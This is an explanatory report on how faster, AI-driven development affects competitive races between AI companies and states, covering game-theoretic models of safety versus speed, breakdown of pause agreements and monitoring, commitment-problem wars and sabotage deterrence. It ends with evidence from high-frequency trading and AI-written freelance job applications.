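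The effect of extra resources on safety also depends on the critical number. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they have enough to spend on both safety and speed. Above the critical number, it makes AGI more dangerous. A company whose AI systems do the work of a thousand extra researchers in effect has more resources, which it can put into either safety or speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result suggests that the same AI tools could make a race between two companies safer and a race among many more dangerous. Even if AI could speed up safety and capabilities work equally, companies might use it in a way that speeds up one more than the other.

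In some models, adding competitors can reduce the risk. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes some unknown limit. In equilibrium they all take the same risk, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels of risk can last. The danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the effect of adding teams depends on μ, which measures how much skill matters. If each team knows only its own skill and considers a rival's success half as bad as a disaster, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when μ is 1, but lowers it from 3% to 1.3% when μ is 5. When μ is 5, only the less skilled teams gamble, and the winner is less likely to be one of them if there are five teams.

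There is a stronger case for keeping safety work in step with capabilities than for having fewer AI companies. The case for fewer companies holds when cutting corners gives a company a large lead, as it would if capabilities sped up more than safety work. Even then, in Polborn's model, the number of companies may matter less than how reckless the most reckless one is.

### Short races and long ones

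Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, find that whether unsafe development is a problem for the racers as a group depends on how far away the prize is. In their model, players must complete W steps. The first to finish each step earns a small benefit, and the first to finish the last step wins a large prize, with ties shared. Safe players move at speed 1 and take precautions that reduce their earnings. Unsafe players skip the precautions and move at a higher speed, s, but risk a setback that wipes out all their earnings. Players can always play safe, always play unsafe, or start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. In a simulated population of 100, players gradually copy the strategies that earn the most.

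In a short race, the prize is worth far more per step than the benefits along the way. Two unsafe players split the prize just as two safe players would, but reach it s times as fast. As a group, they do better than two safe players if s times their chance of avoiding a setback is more than 1. When s is 1.5, the risk of a setback must be below 33%.

An individual is more strongly tempted to play unsafe, because an unsafe player takes the whole prize from a safe one. If safe and unsafe opponents are equally common, a safe player wins half a prize half the time and nothing otherwise. An unsafe player wins a whole prize against safe opponents and half a prize against unsafe ones, and wins sooner, but risks losing it to a setback. The population settles on safe play only if the risk of a setback is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if all played safe, but the population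 still moves towards unsafe play. Copying an opponent's last move does not help, because a player who starts safe falls behind an unsafe rival before they can copy it.

In a long race, the benefits along the way matter more than the prize. Han and colleagues set the prize at 10,000 points and the benefit at 4 points per step. Over 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 points per step, and unsafe play dominates when the risk of a setback is 60%. Over a million steps, the prize is worth 0.01 points per step, and safe strategies prevail at the same risk. For some low risks in long races, safe strategies prevail even though the players would earn more as a group by taking chances, so a regulator who enforced safety would make them worse off.

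The model measures a race's length in steps, so a company that completes each step in half the time is still in the same race. The result therefore does not prove that faster AI progress makes races more dangerous. AI would shorten the race only if it let companies reach the goal in fewer steps, for instance because automated research made several generations of products unnecessary. A larger prize has the same effect as fewer steps, because the result depends on the prize per step compared with the benefits along the way.

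The speed advantage s is a closer match for the uneven speed-up, because skipping safety work saves proportionately more time when that work lags behind. When unsafe players move three times as fast as safe ones instead of 1.5 times, the two critical risks rise to 67% and 89%. Unsafe play then wins at some risks that previously deterred it, and the players as a group prefer it at some risks where they previously preferred safety. Doubling capabilities in Fudenberg and Koh's model had the same effect. In both models, a large enough advantage from speed makes racing in the racers' joint interest as well as their individual interest.

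Han and colleagues count only the players' earnings when judging which outcome is best. They checked that their results hold if one player's setback also harms the others, but the model leaves out harm to the public. At a setback risk of 30% and a speed advantage of 1.5, they would leave an unsafe race alone, which would be poor advice if each setback also harmed thousands of customers.

### What people do in a laboratory race

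Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a similar race online. Each player represented a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the player forward 1 step, and an unsafe one 1.5. Unsafe choices also earned more points each round. Against a safe opponent, an unsafe choice earned 2.4 points and a safe one 1. Against an unsafe opponent, they earned 2 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or each player won 50 if they tied.

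A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk that Fernández Domingos and Han set at 10%, 60% or 90%. The pace of the race and the rivalry were the same at all three risk levels, so the experiment tests how people respond to danger and to each other, but not to speed.

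The risk of a setback should have mattered a great deal. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe development would earn 68 each if they avoided a setback. Allowing for setbacks, they would average about 61 points each with a maximum risk of 10%, 27 with 60% and 7 with 90%.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose unsafe development less often at 90% than at 60%, and they expected players' general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices. But players chose unsafe development about equally often at both levels, and those more willing to gamble in the separate task were not noticeably more likely to choose it. The researchers later added the 10% version to test whether a bigger difference would appear at low risk. In the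 rounds after the first, they found no statistically significant difference between that version and the other two after accounting for the state of the race.

The experiment casts some doubt on the argument that greater danger produces restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies respond to a higher hazard because they calculate how much it would hurt them. The players in the experiment bore all of the danger themselves and saw their accumulated risk on the screen, yet raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no clear difference to how they played. Companies with analysts and billions at stake may calculate more carefully than people playing for a small payment, but their risk is also much harder to estimate than that of the players, who were shown theirs.

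The researchers then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 participants for patterns they had not predicted. The strongest was that players copied each other. If a player was level with the opponent and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds that the player would choose unsafe development next by about 1.8. Players who began with an unsafe choice were also more likely to make unsafe choices later.

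The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step of a lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice, so players who were behind took more risks. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, those further ahead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to make another. The researchers also warn that these are associations. Each move depends on everything before it, so a player who seems to be copying an opponent may be reacting to something earlier in the race.

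If competitors do copy each other's shortcuts, the copying matters more in a fast race than the experiment could show. A company that cuts corners because its rival did so last quarter may have time to learn that the rival regretted it. If both release a new model every few weeks, each may have copied the other several times before either learns the consequences of the first shortcut.

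## Why might a fast race break agreements between rivals?

When a race speeds up, an agreement to hold back can break in two ways. One party may cheat and build a lead before the others notice. Or a rival may attack a state that has kept all its promises, because the rival expects to be much weaker soon and cannot count on being treated well then.

### Cheating that stays hidden until deployment

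In the previous section's pacing model, each company could see the other's capabilities immediately. In practice, a company can keep a powerful system secret for months after building it. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to include this delay. A system earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible only when its developer deploys it, a fixed time L after building it. Suppose both companies have promised to develop at the safety speed g, but one races at speed 1 instead. Its rival doesn't notice for a time L, and by then the cheat has a lead of L(1 − g). The rival can start racing too, but it never closes the gap because both have the same top speed.

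If the top speed is k instead of 1, the hidden lead is L(k − g). With a lag of one year and g at 0.5, a top speed of 1 gives the cheat a lead of 0.5, or half a year of development at the original top speed. If AI doubles the top speed to 2 and safety work stays at 0.5, the lead triples to 1.5 because the gap between the top speed and the speed of safety work has tripled.

Whether such a lead can break the agreement depends on the hazard. Below the lower cutoff from the previous section, companies cannot sustain pacing, however short the lag. Above the upper cutoff, where a company gains by slowing down no matter what its rival does, pacing can last at any lag. Between the cutoffs, pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than some maximum, at which cheating and keeping the agreement are worth the same. Fudenberg and Koh prove this for hazards that never rise above the upper cutoff, however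 far capabilities get ahead of safety.

The next table applies their formula to the constant-hazard example from the previous section.

| What speeds up | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.1 years |
| Capabilities, by 30% | 6 months |
| Capabilities, twofold | None |
| Capabilities and hazard, twofold | 10 months |
| Capabilities, safety work and hazard, twofold | 7.1 years |

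A 30% increase in the speed of capabilities has a large effect because it almost removes the reason for pacing. Racing together is now worth 0.38 units of starting profit, close to the 0.40 for pacing, so even a short head start makes cheating the better choice. When everything doubles in speed, the companies can tolerate a slightly longer lag, since they reach the later profits sooner and their discount rate hasn't changed. If they also deploy twice as fast, the actual lag halves. The inputs are illustrative, so the table is evidence of how sensitive an agreement can be to an uneven speed-up, but not much evidence of how many months of lag a real agreement could tolerate.

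AI could shorten the lag by speeding up release cycles, or lengthen it if companies keep their best systems internal for longer to use in their own research. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an independent evaluator working inside the company. Each company could then respond sooner if its rival broke the agreement, so both would have less reason to break it.

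### When better monitoring makes things worse

Faster news about a rival does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can stop developing a dangerous technology but cannot start again. Only development is dangerous, so the danger ends once both have stopped, and both keep earning from what they have built. The company that stops first takes a risk, because its technology stays the same while its rival's improves, and the danger continues until the rival learns that it has stopped and stops too.

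In the main example, if one unit of time is taken as a year, a race that continues leads to disaster after a year on average. Each company can expect 10 times its current yearly profit if both stop now, 1.18 times if neither ever stops, and 0.74 times if it stops but its rival never does. When each sees immediately what the other does, both stop at once.

If news that one company has stopped takes more than 15 years on average to reach the other, neither gains by stopping first. Endless racing, which makes disaster certain, is then an equilibrium. Both stopping at once is still an equilibrium too, so slow monitoring can sustain a race but doesn't make one inevitable. The threshold is as long as 15 years, even though disaster is due in one, because stopping together is worth so much more than racing. Stopping first is as good for a company as racing on if the news has about a 6% chance of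 arriving before the disaster.

Faster development does not necessarily change this limit. If profits respond 50% faster to development and the hazard rises by the same proportion, the break-even delay is still 15 years. If the hazard stays the same, the delay falls to about eight years, because racing then brings more profit for the same danger.

Faster monitoring can undermine an agreement to stop when each company suspects that its rival might never stop under any circumstances. Even if both are willing to stop on the agreed date, each is tempted to keep going until it sees proof that the other has stopped. When news is slow, waiting for that proof means racing through a long period of danger. Faster news shortens the wait and so makes it more tempting. But if both companies wait, neither stops, because each is waiting for proof that the other hasn't given.

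Suppose each company thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. The effect of monitoring then depends on its speed:

| Average delay before news of a stop | What can happen |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Willing companies may stop together, or race forever |
| Between 0.6 and 2.3 years | Both race forever |
| Less than 0.6 years | Stopping first can pay, so endless racing is no longer certain |

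Shortening the monitoring delay from three years to one would therefore remove the only chance of stopping, but shortening it to a few months would restore that chance.

In the example, this reversal occurs only when each company puts the chance that its rival would ever stop between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, better monitoring never rules out a stop. Below about 5%, the companies race forever however good the monitoring is. These figures are low because surviving is worth so much more than racing, and they would be higher if less were at stake. The practical risk is an inspection scheme that is good enough that a company loses little by waiting for its rival to stop, but too slow to protect the company that stops first.

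### Why an agreement to pause may run out

An agreement can also become harder to enforce while everyone complies with it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagines two countries that agree to stop improving AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. One is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed development on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader had stopped. This is twice its original lag because 81% of its progress came from knowledge that spread from the leader, and it has less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes. The leader would therefore have 12 months to discover the breach and restart.

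During the pause, the gap between the two countries' AI systems stays the same. But both countries keep installing computing power, which doubles every six months in the model, so a secret programme that starts later has more of it to use and catches up sooner. After 24 months of full compliance, the follower would need only 5.74 months to catch up. An inspection system that was fast enough at the start of the pause may be too slow by then.

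The countries could monitor each other more intensively, but there is a limit to how much they will spend on it. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks the agreement and the other does not respond, and 1 if both race. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, both race, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches about 32%. If monitoring produces findings at an average rate of m a month, the chance of discovery within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence therefore requires m to be at least 0.383/w.

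Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m. Before subtracting that, the agreement is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept m above about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months, and it shrinks to that length 18.9 months into the pause.

| Month of the pause | Time to catch up (months) | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
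|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24, enough monitoring could still deter cheating. But with that much monitoring, the agreement would be worth 0.70 to each country, less than the 1 it would get from racing, so both would refuse to pay for it.

If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement fails sooner, at month 10.9. A slow response can also make it fail at month 10.9, if the leader needs two months to restart after discovering a breach. An agreement that also froze each country's stock of chips would keep the window from shrinking, but the countries would have to give up whatever else they wanted the chips for.

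Two changes would make the agreement last longer. The first is to halve the cost of monitoring, which AI-assisted inspection might help to do. This extends the agreement to month 31.8, after which too little of the 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed. If the cost doubles instead, the agreement can never start. The second change is for the countries to commit to the same level of safety research and check that each carries it out. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe under the agreement by 32%. Reducing the assumed 10% risk by that much raises the value of complying to 2.6 and extends the agreement to month 25.5. The extension disappears if checking the safety research adds more than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

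When rivals are more evenly matched, there is less time before the follower catches up. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. The agreement could not start in that case at the original cost of monitoring, but it could at half that cost.

All these dates come from illustrative inputs. Gan takes some from a published scenario, assumes others, and says no evidence guides the figures for how much countries value survival and control. Gan also assumes that overtaking the leader's frozen position is decisive, which is open to doubt. If the follower broke out on the first day and the leader waited out the full 36 months, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, so by that measure the breakout would achieve little. Deterrence also does not make a breakout unlikely to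 succeed, since at the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of escaping discovery in time.

The agreement also depends on a believable threat by the leader to restart if its rival cheats. The scenario that Gan draws on has much higher risks, with an 80% chance that a race ends in catastrophe, so the leader would rather let its rival cheat than join a race. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and the agreement can then last only until month 10.4. Greater danger therefore weakens the threat that makes restraint possible, whereas in the pacing model it favoured restraint.

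Even if these doubts are right, a pause on AI development does not preserve the time available to respond to a breach. If computing power keeps growing during the pause, inspectors have to get faster to provide the same protection.

### A promise that a rising power cannot make

Perfect monitoring would remove the danger of a secret breakout, but rivals could still fight over a change in power that both can see coming. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) are standard references for this argument. A state that expects to grow stronger would like to promise to treat its rival well, but nothing will oblige it to keep that promise once it is stronger. The rival knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

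A simple model shows when this happens. Two states share benefits worth 1 a year, such as territory or influence. The declining state would win a war today with probability p. The winner takes all future benefits, but war destroys a share d of them for good. Each state values next year's benefits at q times this year's. Fighting now is therefore worth

p(1 − d) / (1 − q)

to the declining state. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most the whole of this year's benefits, worth 1. Next year, its chance of winning will have fallen by D, and the rising state will offer only enough to stop it fighting then. Waiting is worth at most

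1 + q(p − D)(1 − d) / (1 − q).

Fighting is worth more when

D > (1 − q)(1 − p(1 − d)) / (q(1 − d)).

Suppose p is 0.6, d is 0.2 and q is 0.9. The declining state then fights if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than about 7 percentage points within a year. If it expects to lose ten points in that year, fighting is worth 4.8 and waiting is worth at most 4.6. If it loses the ten points evenly over ten years instead, the rising state can keep the peace in the first year by giving it about 55% of the benefits, and similar concessions work in each later year.

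War in this example is a coordination failure. Peace is worth 10 to the two states together and war only 8, so some ways of dividing the benefits of peace would leave both better off than fighting. But those divisions require the stronger state to be generous later, when it no longer needs to be. The 7-point threshold assumes that it will give away as little as it can. If the weaker state could count on receiving everything that the two save by avoiding war, it would fight only over a fall of more than 32 points. A way for a rising power to commit itself to sharing more could therefore do a lot to prevent war.

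In this case, too, even a uniform speed-up can do harm. Suppose a state is losing 2 points a year, well below the threshold for fighting. If everything, including diplomacy, moves four times as fast, it loses 8 points a year and fights. More frequent talks don't solve the problem, because even with continuous bargaining the threshold would be about 6.8 points a year. The rising state can offer at most a full year's benefits each year, and its rival values those benefits the same as before, but the offer now has to make up for a loss of power four times as large.

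Patience makes agreements harder to sustain here, although it helped cooperation in the repeated games. A patient state cares more about the years in which it will be weak. If q rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the threshold falls from about 7 points to 3.4.

The threshold also depends on how destructive the war would be. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.9, it changes as follows:

| Share of benefits that war destroys | Fall within a year that makes the declining state fight |
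|---|---|
| 5% | 5 points |
| 20% | 7 points |
| 50% | 16 points |
| 90% | No fall is large enough |

The last row resembles nuclear deterrence. If war would ruin both states, the weaker one puts up with its decline, however fast it comes.

### How AI might shift the balance

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race between the United States and China could end with a country's rival overtaking it, with war, or with humanity losing control of AI. Part of their case for the risk of war is that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. Some analysts fear that a much more capable AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. A state that expected its rival to achieve this would have a reason to act before it lost its deterrent.

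Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon doubts this. He argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Other analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. If they are right, the actual shift in power would be small. But a state decides whether to fight based on the shift it expects. In the model with a threshold of 7 points, suppose a state sees a 20% chance that its rival will make a breakthrough this year that would cut the state's chance of winning by 40 points. The expected fall is 8 points, so the state attacks, even though the breakthrough probably would not have come.

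AI also makes such expectations unreliable. Rendall and colleagues point out that states can count planes and missiles more easily than AI capabilities, and that existing tests of AI are imprecise. One side may also have suffered a cyberattack without knowing it. Two states could then both believe they would win, which can cause a war even if power is not shifting. Having less time to decide adds to the danger. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state losing ground might let machines control the launch of its nuclear weapons, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

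Rendall and colleagues conclude that the United States should avoid provoking a race, since they think China does not yet appear determined to build superintelligence first. The model partly supports this advice, because a government that announces it will soon dominate its rivals makes them expect a greater decline, whether or not it can deliver. Rendall and colleagues also mention that advanced AI might help states make binding commitments. This would address the cause of the problem, but the ability to make such commitments would have to arrive before the shift in power it was meant to make safe.

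### Would threats of sabotage keep the peace?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that fear of attack can deter states from trying to dominate one another through AI. A state that tried would expect its rivals to sabotage its projects, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking its data centres. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

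A threat to disable a rival's data centres could make up for a weakness in the deployment-lag model. In that model, a company can respond to a breach only by racing, and the cheater keeps its lead. A state that can carry out the threat can take away some of that lead, so hidden development is worth less and an agreement could survive a longer lag.

However, the state still has to discover the project in time, and it has no missiles to count. Its threat also has to be believable, so sabotage must be better for the state than doing nothing. Gan's high-risk example shows how this can fail. If sabotage would probably lead to nuclear war, a rival might reasonably doubt that the state would carry it out. Gan also notes an argument by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum that advances in technology can make deterrence temporary. A project might become too dispersed or too well defended to attack, and a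 faster race would leave less time before that happened.

The commitment problem raises a further objection. Threats of sabotage would be most believable if sabotage destroyed little, but a declining state is also most willing to carry out attacks of that kind. In the earlier table, reducing the destruction from 20% to 5% lowers the threshold from about 7 points to 5. A state could then attack a rival that had broken no agreement, just because the rival was about to grow stronger. The comparison is imperfect because sabotage delays a rival without settling the dispute, so the attacker might have to repeat it, and the victim might retaliate. Still, a capacity for sabotage that deters a bid for dominance can also be used against ordinary progress, which may be hard to distinguish from such a bid.

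*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that the danger of AI itself will not hold rivals back once a race is under way. Suppose the first state to deploy has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that does 100 units of harm to each state. The expected loss is 30 each for the state that deploys and the one that waits, so the disaster does not change the advantage of going first. The same would be true if it did 1,000 units of harm to each. Tan finds that a more harmful disaster makes things worse, because it widens the range of conditions in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

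Tan's result depends on the assumption that waiting does not reduce the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, waiting does reduce it, so greater danger can restrain a leading company. Tan's argument applies when the rival would deploy at the same risk even if the state held back. It may fit the last months of a close race better than earlier years, when a state that held back could still influence its rival. Tan recognises this difference and cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the period before a race begins, in which a large enough danger can make cooperation stable.

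In Tan's analysis, verification slows the race during development but makes it less stable near the end, when one side may be about to break out. Tan proposes that the winner share its gains, so that coming second is less harmful. Sharing would also reduce a declining state's reason to attack. But the winner would have to keep its promise to share after it has won. A court might hold a company to such a promise, whereas a state with a decisive lead could break it, and a rival that expects this will trust the promise less from the start.

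## What happened when machines sped up trading and job applications?

Machines have already sped up competition in share trading and online hiring. Trading firms race to react first to news. All the leading firms got faster, and the prize for winning stayed about the same. Job applicants can now produce a letter in seconds, but employers read no faster than before, and they have lost some of their ability to tell good applicants from bad ones.

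### A race to trade on old prices

Most stock exchanges keep a running list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices, and process messages from traders one at a time in order of arrival. This creates an opportunity known as latency arbitrage, which means profiting from an out-of-date price before its owner can change it. For example:

1. A trading firm offers to sell 1,000 shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at $100.02 each.
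2. The price of futures on the same index jumps in Chicago, so each share in the fund is now worth about $100.10.
3. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer. At the same moment, other fast firms send orders to buy at the old price.
4. If one of those orders arrives first, the buyer gains 8 cents a share, or $80, and the firm that made the offer loses $80.

The firms all saw the same public news. If the seller and nine equally fast firms react, the seller loses the race nine times in ten. To cover these losses, firms that post offers charge a little more when they sell and pay a little less when they buy, so other investors bear the cost.

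Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied this pair of investments from 2005 to 2011, using exchange prices recorded to the millisecond. The median opportunity to profit from a gap between the two prices fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011. But the median profit per unit traded stayed at about 0.08 index points, and the number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility. The researchers estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year. Competition normally shrinks a profit by pushing rivals to offer better prices, but here the profit depends on how far the price has moved, and speed only determines who gets it.

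Budish and his co-authors call the spending on speed a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms share a prize of $10 million a year, and a faster connection costs $3 million a year. If neither buys it, each earns $5 million. If only one buys it, that firm earns $7 million and the other earns nothing. Each firm earns more by buying the connection whatever the other does, so both buy it and earn $2 million each. They are then equally fast, and they face the same choice when the next improvement arrives.

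In the laboratory games described earlier, quick replies helped players cooperate. They help trading firms less because, although trades take microseconds (millionths of a second), rivals may need months to match a firm that breaks restraint by building a faster connection.

### What the races cost

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) identified races between traders using 2.2 billion messages to and from the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015. These messages include failed attempts to trade, which ordinary market data omit, so the researchers could see who lost. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel offers at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

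| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Races in each FTSE 100 share (the 100 largest UK companies) | 537 a day, or about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume | 22% |
| Value of an average race | About £2 |
| Total at stake in UK shares | About £60 million a year |
| Total at stake in shares worldwide | About $5 billion a year |

The margins are so small that in about 4% of races, random delays inside the exchange's computers let the message that arrived second win. The worldwide total is the least certain figure, because it is extrapolated from nine weeks of trading in London. Under other definitions of a race, it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. All these totals leave out bonds, currencies and futures.

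Most of the money at stake moves from some traders to others. Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the buying and selling at old prices but had posted only 42% of the offers that racers took, so they gained overall at other traders' expense. The waste is the money firms spend trying to win, for example on microwave links, custom hardware and rooftops next to exchanges. Firms are unlikely to keep spending more than they expect to win, so the $5 billion is better read as a rough upper limit on the yearly waste than as an estimate.

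Defenders of fast trading argue that computers have made trading much cheaper for ordinary investors, and Aquilina and colleagues agree that electronic trading has cut costs overall. But most of the fall seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, and firms were still measuring their speed in milliseconds around 2011, so the later race to save microseconds can explain little of it. The race costs investors about 0.005% of the amount they trade. That is only 50p on a £10,000 purchase, but it matters more to pension funds and other large investors. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that investors would pay 17% less to trade immediately if there were no such races.

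### Auctions that make a tiny lead worthless

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. If the firm in the earlier example is 5 microseconds slower than its rivals, it loses every race in a continuous market. With an auction every tenth of a second, its slowness would matter only if the news arrived during one particular 5-microsecond window, a 1-in-20,000 chance. Even then, several rivals would bid for its shares in the same auction, pushing the price towards $100.10. Traders could still use fast computers, but they would gain almost nothing from being slightly faster than everyone else.

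Large, established US exchanges have not embraced periodic auctions, according to *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024). A 2020 draft of the paper reports that all 13 US stock exchanges then used continuous trading. Exchanges have a reason to be reluctant, because they sell trading firms faster data feeds and space for computers close to their own. OneChronos, a smaller US trading venue, was offering periodic auctions in 2026, but its report *Periodic Auctions* (2026) says that much US share trading still happens in continuous markets.

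Europe has moved further toward periodic auctions, which handled 7.9% of share trading there in the first quarter of 2026, up from 5.2% a year earlier, according to Cboe's *European Equities Q1 2026 Review* (2026). Continuous order books that show their offers publicly still handled 37.7%. ESMA (2026), the European Union's markets regulator, also found that continuous trading had lost market share since 2022, partly to frequent batch auctions. The growth of periodic auctions has not been steady, though. Rosenblatt's *European Securities Volumes* (2026), a brokerage report, shows them losing about one percentage point of market share in August.

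Cboe runs about 80% of these auctions, so it has a commercial interest in their success. Alex Dalley, its head of European equities, credits their growth to customers who wanted to remove the advantage of speed. However, the *Equity Primary Markets and Trading Report* from AFME, a financial industry association, notes that periodic auctions gained business as an EU cap took effect on "dark" trading, in which venues hide offers until a trade takes place. Some traders may have switched because of the cap rather than to avoid losing races. Unlike the auctions in the original proposal, European auctions last a random length of time.

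Mark Hemsley, who ran the exchange BATS Chi-X Europe, told a conference that it was unclear how a batch auction exchange would work alongside continuous ones. According to Markets Media, Budish argued that such an exchange only had to eliminate latency arbitrage on its own market. Hemsley's exchange later became part of Cboe, which now runs periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, so the two can at least coexist.

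### When a good letter stops meaning much

An employer can learn about an applicant from a tailored job application because writing one takes effort. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how such a signal can work. Suppose a tailored application improves an applicant's prospects by an amount worth $10, and writing one takes a capable applicant $6 worth of effort and a weak applicant $15 worth. Only the capable applicant writes one, so the employer can rely on it as a sign of ability. If AI reduces the effort to 50 cents' worth for each applicant, both send one, and the employer learns nothing from it.

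*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short online tasks. The data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, from January 2021 to July 2024. Each applicant named a price and wrote a short proposal. A language model scored each proposal from 0 to 18 on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had read the job details. Near-copies of an applicant's other proposals got no credit for tailoring. The website also recorded how long applicants took to apply after opening a job post.

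Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, applicants spent an average of a minute and a half on each proposal. The same person's proposals tended to score higher when that person spent longer on them, and hired workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In April 2023, the website introduced a tool that wrote proposals for paying members. Proposals written with it later scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, but those that took longer to write tended to score lower. Scores also stopped predicting which hired workers would earn five stars. Time spent still predicted this, but employers cannot see it.

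The next table gives averages per job, followed by the price cut that would improve an applicant's chances as much as a one-standard-deviation improvement in the proposal or in reputation. For the two price-cut rows, the later period starts in March 2024.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer considered | About 12 | About 17 |
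| Value of a better proposal | $26 | $15 |
| Value of a better reputation | $28 | $46 |

AI probably did not cause all of the increase in applications. In the later period, about 46% more people applied, each applicant sent only 23% more applications, and employers posted 17% fewer jobs. AI may have attracted some of the new applicants, but the data don't show which of them would have applied anyway.

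Employers responded by giving more weight to reputation, which on this website depends mostly on a worker's past performance there. Reputation is a weak substitute for an informative proposal. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other characteristics employers can observe explain only about 3% of the variation in ability that proposals used to reveal. Relying on reputation also makes it harder for capable newcomers to get their first job.

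Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on who gets hired by building a model of the market before ChatGPT and then removing written proposals from it. Employers in the model hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Capable workers there tend to need higher pay to make a job worthwhile, so they do badly when applicants can compete only on price. Average wages fell by 5%, and workers' total gains from the market fell by 4%, even though they no longer spent time writing proposals. Employers gained slightly, because paying less more than made up for hiring less capable people.

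These effects come from a simulation that assumes employers learn nothing from proposals. In the actual market, a better proposal in 2024 was still worth more than half of what it had been, so the effect on hiring by then was probably smaller. On the other hand, the simulation leaves out the large increase in applications. Actual winning bids also fell, from $113 to $108, but much else changed over those years. The results may not apply to permanent jobs, where employers can interview or test candidates.

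### Did the speed-up make either contest worse?

Hiring met the first of the four tests of "worse", which is that restraint stops being an equilibrium. Weak applicants used to send generic letters because tailored ones weren't worth the effort, and nobody had to enforce that restraint. Once machines made tailored letters easy to write, these applicants no longer had a reason to hold back. Trading firms had no comparable restraint to lose, because each already gained by buying more speed in 2005.

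The trading evidence favours the view that speed alone does little to change the harm from racing. Trading opportunities lasted about one-fourteenth as long in 2011 as in 2005, yet each remained about as profitable. The exchange's rule of serving whoever comes first rewards the fastest trader, and batch auctions reduce that reward by changing the rule. In hiring, the speed-up was uneven, and some harm followed. The simulated job market loses only about 1% of its total value, but capable workers lose substantially to less capable ones. Because some workers benefit, this is not purely a failure that leaves everyone worse off, as a bidding war over houses near a good school does.

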